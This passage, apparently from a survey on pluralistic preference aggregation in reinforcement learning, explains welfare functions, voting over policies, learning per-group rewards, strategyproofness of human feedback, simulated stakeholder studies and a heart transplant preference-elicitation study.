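| Arithmetic mean (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 | A |
| Geometric mean (Nash) | 3 | 4 | B |
| Minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | 4 | B |

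All three belong to one family, the generalized p-means. For N people with utilities u₁ to u_N, the formula is:

p-mean = ((u₁^p + … + u_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to whoever is worst off. In the example, the choice changes at p = 0.5, where policy A scores ((3 + 1) / 2)² = 4, the same as B.

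These numbers have to be comparable between people. If the second person's utility is measured in units ten times smaller, policies A and B give (9, 10) and (4, 40). The arithmetic mean now favours B and the minimum favours A, the reverse of before. The geometric mean still favours B, because rescaling one person's utility multiplies both policies' scores by the same factor. But the geometric mean depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every original utility gives (19, 11) and (14, 14), with geometric means of about 14.5 and 14, so it now favours A.

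Designers also have to decide whether to average over runs before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose a policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1 in half of its runs, and 1 and 9 in the other half. Each person expects 5, so the minimum of the expected utilities is 5. But in every run one of them gets only 1, so the expected minimum is 1. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first calculation suits policies that run many times, while the second suits cases where a single run matters, such as an epidemic.

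### A small portfolio for every p-mean

Few officials could say whether they want p = 0.5 or p = −2. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a short list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. "Nearly optimal" means reaching at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. The algorithm works upwards:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α) and find the best policy for that value. The p-mean there is never more than 1/α times the minimum, so this policy is also good enough for every lower p.
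2. Search for a higher p up to which the same policy is still guaranteed to reach the fraction α.
3. Find the best policy for that new p, add it to the list and repeat until p reaches 1.

With policies A and B and α = 0.8, the list would contain only B. B is the best choice for low p, and at p = 1 its mean of 4 is exactly 80% of A's 5. With α = 0.9, A would be on the list too. The guarantee applies to total welfare, so the first person might not think 4 is nearly as good as 9.

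Kim and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the list has at most ln κ / ln(1/α) policies, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. For κ = 100, this expression is about 7 at α = 0.5 and 44 at α = 0.9. It does not depend on the number of stakeholders. The number of optimisation problems to solve grows like (ln κ)² × ln ln N / ln(1/α), and each can be a full training run.

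They tested the method in three domains, where formulas supplied every group's utility. The taxi task has four routes competing for one driver, and the disaster task divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. The third uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers and has only enough staff to phone some of them. The table shows how close each list came to the best welfare at its weakest value of p:

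| Domain | Policies on the list | Portfolio method | Values of p picked at random | Policies picked at random | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 | 43 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 | 7 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 44 |

Random values of p did fairly well in two of the domains, so much of the benefit comes from optimising for several welfare functions rather than from choosing p carefully. A version of the method that needs less computation, because it solves only one problem per policy, reached 0.921 for disaster aid with two policies but did not improve with five. All the experiments chose from a fixed set of policies trained beforehand, which makes each problem easy to solve. In the taxi task, the result dropped to 0.87 with a longer list of eight policies, below the intended 0.9, probably because of randomness in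 training.

A shortlist like this is much more useful at a public meeting than a hundred policies on a Pareto front, and nobody has to draw it up by hand. However, someone must first put all the groups' utilities on the same scale.

### Voting over all possible policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid that assumption by letting each person rank policies instead of scoring them. Ranking is difficult because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so they describe each policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. A person's average reward is then a weighted sum of these shares. All achievable sets of shares form a solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. A policy's rank for one person is the fraction of the polytope's volume occupied by policies that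 person likes less.

The simplest case is a town that alternates between a strict and a mild plan. If the next situation is always the same, a policy determines only the share of time under the strict plan, and the solid is a line from 0 to 100%. A policy with 70% strict time ranks above 70% of all policies for a resident who wants as much strictness as possible, and above 30% for one who wants as little as possible. Multiplying either resident's rewards by ten, or adding a constant, doesn't change these ranks, so the method needs no common scale of utility.

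Alamdari and colleagues use the ranks to carry over four rules from ordinary voting:

- Approval voting counts the people for whom a policy beats at least a chosen fraction of all policies, and picks the policy with the most approvals.
- Borda count adds up the fractions that a policy beats for each person.
- The proportional veto core lets any group with x% of the people veto about x% of the policies.
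- Maximum quantile fairness makes the smallest of the fractions as large as possible.

Suppose 60 residents want the strict plan as much of the time as possible and 40 want the mild one. The rules then give quite different policies:

| Rule | Time under the strict plan |
|---|---|
| Borda count | 100% |
| Approval, with a threshold of 80% | 80% to 100% |
| Proportional veto core | about 60% |
| Maximum quantile fairness | 50% |

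When two camps disagree, Borda count gives the majority everything, the veto core divides the time between the camps in proportion to their sizes, and quantile fairness gives both camps equal ranks regardless of size. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, which mathematics can inform only by showing the consequences of each rule.

For quantile fairness, Alamdari and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not depend on how many people there are or how much they disagree. Some policy always beats at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies for everyone. If a town divides its time among three plans and each of three residents objects to a different one, equal shares beat 4/9 of all policies for each resident, and no other division does better for all three. (The paper's own example, in which each person favours a different action, actually gives 5/9 with three actions.)

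The policy at the centre of mass of the solid meets this guarantee without taking anyone's preferences into account, so the algorithm searches for a policy that does better. Beating 37% of all policies may mean very little when most policies are terrible, as they are in insulin dosing.

Another drawback of measuring rank by volume is that it replaces the dependence on utility scales with a dependence on how the actions are listed. Suppose the town's engineers list the mild plan twice, under two names. The line becomes a triangle in which mostly mild policies take up more of the area, and quantile fairness now chooses about 29% strict time instead of 50%, even though nothing has changed for the residents. Duplicates also cause trouble for reward models, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions recent work that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to remove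 their effect.

The rules differ in how hard they are to compute. Finding a policy in the veto core takes polynomial time, given a way of measuring volumes. Each of n people in turn removes the worst 1/n of the original volume from what remains, and any policy left over is in the core. Quantile fairness is similarly tractable. Finding an approval winner is NP-hard when the threshold is above 7/8, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. It is not known whether Borda count is equally hard. For both approval and Borda count, Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a standard technique that can be slow but often works in practice.

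In their experiments, up to ten simulated stakeholders wanted different warehouses monitored, and an inspector could visit only one site at a time. Five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, gave 243 possible situations. The researchers estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies. They gave the stakeholders rewards on very different scales, then rescaled each person's results from 0 to 1. With five stakeholders, one per warehouse, the geometric mean of the rescaled results was 0.05 for the utilitarian rule, 0.22 for the egalitarian rule and about 0.54 for both Borda count and quantile fairness.

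This shows that mismatched scales can badly distort a welfare function. It is weaker evidence against welfare functions in general, because the main comparison leaves out a utilitarian rule applied to the rescaled rewards. The method also needs a list of all states and the probabilities of moving between them. The pandemic simulator, whose observations each contain 312 numbers, has far too many states to list.

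### Learning a separate reward for each party

*Policy Aggregation* starts from known reward functions, but a consultation produces only answers. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study how to learn the rewards of several parties from existing comparisons. A party can be one person or a group, such as shop owners, and the data records which party gave each answer.

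Their opening example shows why the labels matter. Half the population assigns three options A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data, every comparison comes out even, and a single reward model has no reason to prefer B. With separate rewards, the geometric mean and the minimum both pick B, which gives everyone 0.5. (The arithmetic mean is still indifferent.)

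Learning a separate reward for each party takes more data, so Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties' rewards share a structure. Each reward is linear in d features but depends only on a small number r of combinations of them, which are the same for all parties. For example, dozens of measurements in an epidemic might reduce to health, income and freedom, and the parties would differ only in the weights they give these three. The algorithm estimates the shared combinations from everyone's answers and each party's weights from its own answers. It then chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, so that it does not favour a policy because it overestimated rewards that the comparisons did not cover.

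For M parties with n comparisons each, the squared error in a party's estimated reward grows like this, leaving out constants:

single party: d / n

several parties: (r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 features, 2 shared combinations, 500 parties and δ = 0.05, the numerator falls from 100 to about 17. With few parties or many combinations, sharing may not help. In the paper's simulation, with 24 features, 3 combinations and 24 parties, the same calculation gives about 44, compared with 24 for a single party. The joint method still did better than estimating each party separately, so the formula is too pessimistic for this case.

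The shortfall in welfare is at most proportional to the square root of this error and to a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The party with the worst coverage determines this factor, so if farmers answered only questions about hospitals, the guarantee would be weak for everyone. The bound is the same for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare functions, so the amount of data needed is no reason to choose one over another.

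In the simulation, the parties formed three clusters with different preferences, and a formula generated their answers. Two pooled reward models fell substantially short of the best geometric mean, even with 3,000 or more comparisons per party. Giving each party equal weight in the pooled data did not close the gap.

This method also has the comparability problem. Comparisons reveal only differences in return, so Zhong and colleagues have to set the zero point themselves by adding a constant that keeps all values positive. They acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy, just as adding 10 changed the choice between A and B. The scale is also doubtful, because it depends on how consistently people answer. A utilitarian rule would give the preference of a resident who picks the same plan 95% of the time about three times as much weight as that of one who picks it 73%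 of the time, though the first may simply have paid more attention.

### Strategic answers

Zhong and colleagues assume that everyone answers truthfully. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count, people can sometimes gain by lying. In the first lockdown example, the mild plan won with a Borda count of 0.7, against 0.6 for the strict plan. If 21 of the 60 residents who favour the strict plan pretend to like the mild plan least, the mild plan's count falls to 0.595 and the strict plan wins. These residents can still be truthful about their favourite, but they need a fair idea of how others will answer.

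Averages are even easier to manipulate. Suppose three residents think critical illness should count 60, 100 and 140 times as much as strictness. If a designer averages these weights, as in a study of heart transplant allocation, the result is 100. The third resident can raise it to her preferred 140 by claiming 260. If the designer used the median instead, any claim above 100 would leave the result at 100, and a lower claim could only move it further from her view.

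In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined whether methods that learn from several people's comparisons are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others answer. The utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximises the minimum utility across people. In the worst case, one dishonest respondent can make the utilitarian policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, one person disagrees with everybody else and gains influence by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to no one.

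Removing every incentive to misreport preferences can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k respondents, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The 1/k result is a worst case, and special kinds of preferences allow better rules, such as taking the median.

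Their own method builds on the median. It fits a separate reward function to each respondent's answers, takes the median of each weight and, like Zhong and colleagues, chooses the policy cautiously in view of the remaining uncertainty. The most a respondent can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), for d features and n answers each. The loss in average welfare is at most about:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

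This again leaves out constants and the coverage of the data. More respondents reduce the first term but increase the second. With 4 features and 100 respondents, the first term is 0.2, but reducing the second to 1 would take 40,000 answers from each person. These are upper limits, and a real study might need far fewer answers, but nobody could rely on this guarantee to run a consultation.

The method also requires policies that can adjust each feature independently. A pandemic policy can't do this, because looser restrictions usually mean more infections. Other researchers have proposed payments that give people a reason to answer honestly, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. For example, if a town charged residents according to how much their answers changed the lockdown, few would probably answer.

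## Simulations with several stakeholder groups

Many decisions affect a few groups with different roles, such as patients and physicians, or an aid organisation and the households it serves. Researchers have simulated such groups to study how a policy might balance their preferences or adapt to each group. In all the simulations below, the researchers wrote the groups' preferences themselves, as formulas or short instructions.

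### One weight for patients and physicians

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which patients and health providers ranked six features of cholesterol drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, and next about how and how often they would take the drug. Providers ranked how and how often the drug is taken last. Training a model on the pooled answers would hide this difference, so PiPrO uses a separate parameter for the balance between the two groups.

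The researchers generated 10,000 synthetic cases, each with one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. Each case has a community version and a physician version, which the language model Llama 3.1 turned into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A small neural network scores the two embeddings separately, and PiPrO mixes the scores:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

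A final step converts the combined score into a predicted probability. The network learns from the true outcomes throughout training. After 100 rounds, the algorithm also starts to adjust α by policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique. It tries random values of α and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward depends on how often the model's yes-or-no recommendation agrees with each group's feedback. A mild penalty discourages values of α far from 0.5.

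The simulated community gives feedback on every case. It reports the true outcome, but the program flips this answer with a set probability, called the noise. Physicians give feedback on only a random sample of cases. With a set probability, called the bias, they answer that the patient will take the medicine, regardless of the true outcome.

The model learned to predict the outcome well. Its mean squared error on new cases fell from about 0.16 to about 0.02, and its predicted probabilities ended up off by 9 to 10 percentage points on average. The weight moved as follows:

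| Community feedback | Physician feedback | Learned α |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | rose to nearly 1 in the published example |
| noisy | accurate | towards 0, favouring physicians |
| accurate | biased | towards 1, favouring the community |
| noisy | biased | about 0.5 |

Templin and colleagues also tried fixed values of the weight α under four conditions. In all four, the squared error was lowest when α was roughly 0.4 to 0.6. When only one group's feedback was faulty, the learned weight moved away from this range.

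The reward probably explains this. Suppose the model is always right, the community's feedback matches the outcome in 80% of cases and the physicians' in 95%. If the reward is the α-weighted average of the two agreement rates, it equals 0.8α + 0.95(1 − α), which is highest at α = 0. Even with a small difference in agreement, the reward is highest when one group gets all the weight, and only the penalty limits how far α moves. Yet both versions of a case contain information about the outcome, so the best prediction uses both. The rise of α to nearly 1 with accurate feedback is harder to justify, because the two groups were equally reliable. The scarcity of physician feedback may have caused it.

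A more basic problem is that the simulated "preferences" are corrupted versions of the true outcome, so a group that disagrees with the outcome is always mistaken. Real preferences can differ from the outcome without being errors, as when patients in the cholesterol survey said how often they wanted to take a drug. If real patients answered according to such wishes, PiPrO could treat their disagreement with the outcome data as noise and shift weight to the physicians. PiPrO also uses a single α for every case, so it cannot favour patients on convenience and physicians on effectiveness.

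PiPrO makes only one prediction per case, and no action changes what happens to the patient next. The study therefore tests a way of weighting two sources of feedback, but not how that weighting would work in a policy that guides a whole course of treatment.

### Households that can refuse

People also react to policies, and a policy that ignores this may fail. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated an organisation that distributes something like solar panels or cook stoves to 15 households over 25 rounds. Each household accepts a service with a probability equal to its trust in the organisation, a number between 0 and 1. After every round, trust changes according to two formulas:

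influence = 0.8 × own benefit + 0.2 × fairness among neighbours

new trust = 0.5 × influence + 0.5 × old trust

A household's benefit is the average quality of the services it has received. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated for the household and its neighbours. If a household receives nothing and its only neighbour receives something, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, so fairness is also 0.5. A household without neighbours always has a fairness of 1. Households with many neighbours are more likely to notice unequal treatment and lose trust.

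These settings keep trust low whatever the organisation does. The budget is 1 per round for 15 households, so the average benefit cannot exceed 1/15, or about 0.067. Even with equal shares, influence is only 0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.25, and trust moves halfway towards that value each round. A community that starts with average trust of 0.8 would end at about 0.25 under the fairest possible policy. The policies can still be compared with one another, but a fall in trust is not in itself evidence of bad service.

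The organisation's policy maximises this reward:

reward = (1 − c) × (average benefit + share of households served) / 2 + c × unspent budget

The parameter c expresses how much the organisation wants to save. Trust does not appear in the reward and matters only because distrustful households refuse services. Balepur and colleagues compared three versions of the policy. The trust-unaware version uses only information about who is connected to whom. The trust-aware version also uses each household's initial trust and information about how trust changes. The learned-trust version has to estimate trust from the households' acceptances and refusals.

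At c = 0.75 or above, the trust-aware and trust-unaware policies gave almost nothing to anyone. The organisation scored well and the allocation counted as fairly equal, but trust fell. At c = 0.5, both policies tended to give a little to one or two households and nearly nothing to the rest, because the reward counts every household that receives more than a small threshold.

At c = 0.5, when average initial trust was below 0.67, the trust-aware policy served the organisation better than the unaware one, but it did not make the allocation fairer or raise trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the policy used the trust information to skip households that would probably refuse. When initial trust was higher, the trust-aware policy led to a fairer allocation and more trust than the unaware one, but the organisation did worse. They found no clear pattern at other values of c.

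The learned-trust policy had less information, yet in most settings it treated households more equally and kept more of their trust than the trust-unaware policy, while the organisation did worse. The researchers attribute this to cautious estimates. Their algorithm, as printed, adds equal amounts to the counts of acceptances and refusals after each round, which pulls every estimate towards one half. Few households would then have very low estimates, so the policy would have less reason to skip them. If this is the cause, the benefit comes from the pull towards one half rather than from learning what households think.

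They also tested a service quota on the trust-aware policy. Whenever fewer than half of the households are served, an outside authority lowers the organisation's reward by 0.5 times the share of households left unserved. If 3 of 15 households receive a service, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. At c = 0.25, the quota benefited both the organisation and the community. At c = 0.5, it raised fairness and trust but lowered the organisation's reward. When the organisation cared mostly about saving, the quota reduced both fairness and trust because the policy served some households and neglected others.

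Each result is an average of only five runs, and the researchers chose the numbers in the trust formulas themselves. The simulation also allows only one reason for refusing a product. A real household may refuse a new cook stove because it prefers its old one, and a policy that treats this as distrust might improve the quality of a stove the household doesn't want.

### A separate policy for each group

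The organisation in the trust simulation has to use one policy for everybody, but a product such as a self-driving car could have a different policy for each group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm, SVSL-P, that finds the groups and trains a policy for each.

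They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but differ in how much it matters. Suppose one drive scores 8 for progress and 2 for safety, and another scores 5 and 6. Everybody can agree that the second drive is safer. A respondent who weights progress at 0.8 and safety at 0.2 still prefers the first, by 6.8 to 5.2, while one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 prefers the second, by 5.6 to 4.4. The algorithm therefore asks each respondent which drive does better on each value, and also which one they prefer overall. It proceeds as follows:

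1. Fit one reward function per value, and a set of weights for each group, to an initial collection of comparisons.
2. Train a policy network that takes the weights as an input, so that one network can act for any group.
3. Ask a random selection of respondents to compare new runs of this policy.
4. Assign each respondent to the group whose weights best reproduce their answers, refit the rewards and weights, and return to step 2.

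The researchers tested the algorithm in two small simulated worlds. In the first, a firefighter balances professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and the 15 simulated respondents have five sets of weights among them. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination, pedestrian safety and comfort, and the 28 respondents have 14 sets of weights among them. All answers come from known reward functions.

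One competitor, SVSL, is the group's earlier algorithm, which learns only from the initial comparisons. The other comes from Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective*, who prove that preferences can produce policies across the entire Pareto front. Their method doesn't form groups, so the researchers added a step that matches each respondent to the nearest of a fixed set of weights. The table gives averages over ten runs:

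| Method | Firefighter: answers reproduced | Firefighter: largest loss | Car: answers reproduced | Car: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| Mu and colleagues | 92.2% | 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 0.2 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

The largest loss is the most that can be lost, under any weighting of the values, by using the groups' learned policies instead of the best known ones. In the firefighter task, SVSL reproduced 91.5% of the held-out answers, almost as many as the method of Mu and colleagues, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. Agreement with recorded answers was therefore a poor guide to how the policies would behave. SVSL-P was clearly better than its competitors in the firefighter task. In the car task, its largest loss was smaller than that of the method of Mu and colleagues, but the difference was small compared with the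 variation between runs.

SVSL-P found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five. In the car task, it found only four to six groups, although respondents had 14 different sets of weights. Merging similar people may be reasonable, since 14 policies would be hard to explain and maintain. But the averages can hide a badly served minority. If two of the 28 respondents were matched no better than chance and the other 26 at 94%, the average would still be about 91%.

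Two groups with different weights also sometimes received the same policy, and in the firefighter task fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly on the best known Pareto front. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had tried an earlier version on real-world data, but only for single decisions. They say real applications would need fewer questions. A real population might also disagree about what safety means, and this algorithm would try to fit one definition to everyone.

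### Fairness between objectives

When everyone must share one policy, a designer can train it to maximise a welfare function. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted three learning algorithms to this kind of problem. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026) extends the idea to rewards learned from comparisons. Its method, FPbRL, learns one reward function for each objective and then trains a single policy to maximise welfare across the objectives.

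An earlier version of FPbRL used the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts utilities from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. In the form *LEMUR* (2026) uses, each weight is half the one before it. With two utilities, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Utilities of 9 and 1 then have a welfare of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 9, or about 3.7, so the function ranks them below utilities of 4 and 4, whose welfare is 4.

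Siddique and colleagues compared FPbRL with other techniques, using synthetic teachers to answer the comparisons. Some teachers were short-sighted or deviated from their own preferences, and others had their feedback disturbed. The researchers report that the resulting policies were efficient and fair to the objectives even with these imperfect answers.

The method seeks fairness between objectives, which need not correspond to groups of people. If the objectives are speed and comfort, a balanced policy may still serve every rich neighbourhood better than every poor one. The synthetic teachers' preferences are also based on welfare, so they already favour balanced results. A shop owner comparing two lockdowns is more likely to judge them by their effect on her shop. If stakeholders answer this way, a designer would have to record whose interests each answer expresses before applying the welfare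 function.

*LEMUR* learns from several simulated teachers on a task with a running robot, and uses Gini welfare to measure how well the final policy serves them jointly. It doesn't use Gini welfare as a training goal, and leaves fairness between teachers to later work. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of fair policies instead of one, because a policy trained for fixed preferences doesn't suit users whose preferences are unknown or different.

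### Priorities for health calls

An older line of work starts from written requests instead of comparisons. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers. In the simulation, health workers can phone 210 of 2,100 women in each of 12 weeks to encourage them to listen to the messages. Researchers call this a restless bandit, because each woman's listening can change whether she gets a call or not. The Whittle index, a standard rule, estimates how much extra reward a call to each woman would bring, and the system phones the 210 women with the highest values.

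A health worker might write, "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries." A language model then has to turn this request, which can be read in several ways, into a reward function. One reward could count a week of good listening only for women who are both poor and older, so calling a poor young mother would earn nothing. Another could count the week once for low income and once for age, so good listening by a woman in either group would add to the reward, and by a woman in both would add more.

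In an earlier method, the language model both wrote the candidate rewards and chose among them. Its choices sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes harmed a group when a better option for both was available. Verma and colleagues still had the language model write the candidates, with 20 per request, but had a separate component choose among them. This component scores every candidate on each part of the request, usually by simulating the calls, and applies a welfare function that the user selects.

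The scores are estimates, but moderate errors lead to only a limited loss of welfare. Suppose every estimated score is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times the true score. The candidate with the highest estimated welfare then has a true welfare of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the best available, because in the worst case the errors overstate its welfare and understate the best candidate's.

With simulated scores, this method beat all the language-model baselines under all three welfare functions, both on the total gain of the two prioritised groups and on the gain of the group that gained less. When a language model rated the candidates instead, the method did worse but still beat the baselines.

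A further test concerned side effects. Favouring low-income women can take calls away from better-educated ones, which the health worker may not have intended. The table shows the change in listening among the prioritised women and the unintended shift across other characteristics, compared with a policy that has no priorities:

| Who chooses the reward, and on what basis | Gain for prioritised women | Unintended shift |
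|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, also told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Welfare function, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Welfare function, side effects also scored | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects removed the gain and barely reduced the shift. Scoring the side effects cut the shift by about two thirds. The higher gain in the last row is probably partly luck, since adding a second goal should not normally improve the first.

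The language model was Gemini Pro, which is long out of date, and a current model might choose much better on its own. But the advantage of making the trade-off visible doesn't depend on the model. The short lists of policies that Kim and colleagues later tested on the same charity's data have this advantage too.

The women's characteristics and listening histories were real, but the researchers had to invent the effects of the calls because the charity had made too few calls to estimate them reliably. They also wrote the requests by combining "high" or "low" with income, education and age. The welfare function treats the parts of a single request as the "voters" and balances them, so the women and health workers had no vote. Verma and colleagues suggest that the method could also combine requests from several users.

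### Preferences written by researchers

Simulated groups are most useful for finding faults that would remain even if people answered perfectly. A method that fails with simulated respondents designed to fit its assumptions is unlikely to do better with real ones. For example, researchers can see without surveying patients that PiPrO's reward pushes its weight to an extreme, and that SVSL can reproduce most answers and still produce useless policies.

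Success in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulated groups may suit the method better than real ones would. In the value-system study, several respondents had identical weights, so there were clear groups to find. Patients may disagree with one another more than they disagree with physicians, and grouping stakeholders by role would then miss the main conflict.

*Beyond Predictions* uses real loan records in its experiments, but it simulates the preferences of the bank, the applicant and the regulator using simple rules with some added randomness. These assumed preferences can strongly affect the results. In one variant, the bank values a loan only if it expects full repayment, and the applicant wants the loan whether or not repayment is likely. This change made the conflict between performance and fairness stronger, although the loan records were the same.

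Researchers could use such variations to decide what to ask people. Asking applicants what they want is unlikely to change a policy that stays the same under every plausible assumption about their preferences. But if the policy changes when applicants are assumed to care slightly more about the size of the loan, researchers should first ask them how much it matters. Balepur and colleagues plan interviews to check whether their trust formula contains the right factors. Templin and colleagues propose a trial in which patients and clinicians review each recommendation and record their preferences and reasons. The trial would use random assignment to test whether the method improves patients' health and reduces the burden of treatment.

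## A preference study for heart transplant allocation

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people what they wanted from the US system for allocating donor hearts. They averaged the answers into one utility function, trained a policy to choose recipients accordingly, and tested the policy in a simulator built on real patient and donor records.

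### Asking about patients or about outcomes

*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) describes the current US policy for adults, which took effect in October 2018. The policy sorts patients into six levels of medical urgency and combines these with blood type and distance to make 68 tiers. A heart goes to the highest tier with a suitable patient, and within that tier to whoever has waited longest.

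The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees US transplants, is considering switching heart allocation to continuous distribution, the system it already uses for lungs. Under this system, each patient gets a single score, which is a weighted sum of ratings for factors such as urgency and distance from the donor. In an example from *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 out of 100 gets 18.902 points for urgency.

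To help set the weights for lungs, OPTN ran a public exercise in the summer of 2020. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, 44% of them transplant hospital professionals and 31% patients. They saw pairs of attributes, such as medical urgency and being under 18, and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The average participant took eight minutes. When every professional or demographic group counted equally, being under 18 had the highest weight, at 22%, and efficient placement, which mostly means short travel, had the lowest, at 10%.

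Zilberstein and colleagues call these decision-level questions, because they concern how the system should choose between patients. They argue that such questions confuse means with ends. People presumably care who comes first because of consequences such as deaths and years of life, and nobody can tell from a weight what those will be. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, who helped design the lung policy, also stress in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that the outcomes of a given set of weights are hard to anticipate. In the lung simulations, for example, children's transplant rates barely changed once the weight for being under 18 passed 20%, so a disagreement between two participants over whether to set it at 20% or 30% would have made little difference to how many children got lungs.

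An outcome-level question instead asks which of two possible results for the whole system is better. A computer then works out which patients to choose. At least one participant in the lung exercise seems to have wanted something like this. The participant wrote that urgency and survival after a transplant "shouldn't be framed as an either-or" because what matters is the difference between survival with and without a transplant. That difference is the first outcome in the heart study.

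In practice the contrast is less sharp, because outcomes also shaped the policy. After the exercise, in which the 196 participants compared only attributes, OPTN's lung committee compared simulated outcomes for ten sets of weights. It gave urgency and post-transplant survival 25% each, partly because that split had the best overall survival in the simulations. It kept the weight for blood type at 5%, since a weight above 10% could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B. Papalexopoulos and colleagues also gave the committee a tool that calculates weights from desired outcomes. The policy has been in force since 9 March 2023.

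Outcome-level questions can also miss some preferences. The lung score gives 5% of its weight to people who once donated an organ. Someone may believe that these donors have earned priority regardless of the effect on survival rates, but they could not express that view through the heart study's list of outcomes.

### Six outcomes and a linear utility

Zilberstein and colleagues chose the outcomes with clinical experts, not with the respondents. The ranges show how far each one could vary in the questions:

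- Life years gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the waiting list (5 to 22 years).
- Waiting-list survival, the share of patients without a transplant who are alive a year after joining the list (50% to 100%).
- The share of patients who get a transplant within a year of joining (40% to 100%).
- The transplant rate of patients from economically distressed communities (20% to 80%).
- The transplant rate of patients who are biologically hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies against more than half of donors (20% to 80%).
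- The average distance a heart travels (0 to 1,000 miles, where less is better).

The algorithm rescales each outcome so that the worst end of its range is 0 and the best is 1. A respondent's utility is a weighted sum of the six rescaled outcomes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. As in the earlier example of school closures, no set of weights can express a threshold, such as requiring 80% waiting-list survival before any other outcome counts.

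The main mathematical argument for accepting this restriction is a lower bound. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utilities can take any form in which more of a good outcome is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require exponentially many questions in the number of outcomes. In the proof, each person has a private set of acceptable halves of the list and is satisfied only by an outcome that does well on one of them. Satisfying both people requires finding a half that both accept, and there is no general shortcut for doing so.

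There are 184,756 ways to choose half of 20 outcomes, but only 20 ways to choose half of the six in this study. The bound is therefore a good reason not to allow arbitrary utilities in general, but a weak one here, so the evidence for a linear utility has to come from the respondents' answers.

### How one answer cuts the possible weights

Like Shi and Knox's procedure, the algorithm begins with questions that roughly halve the possible weights. Suppose there were only two outcomes, life years with a weight of w and waiting-list survival with a weight of 1 − w. The first question presents two results that would tie at w = 0.5:

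| | Life years per heart | Waiting-list survival | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 18.6 | 80% | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Result B | 15.2 | 90% | 0.6 and 0.8 |

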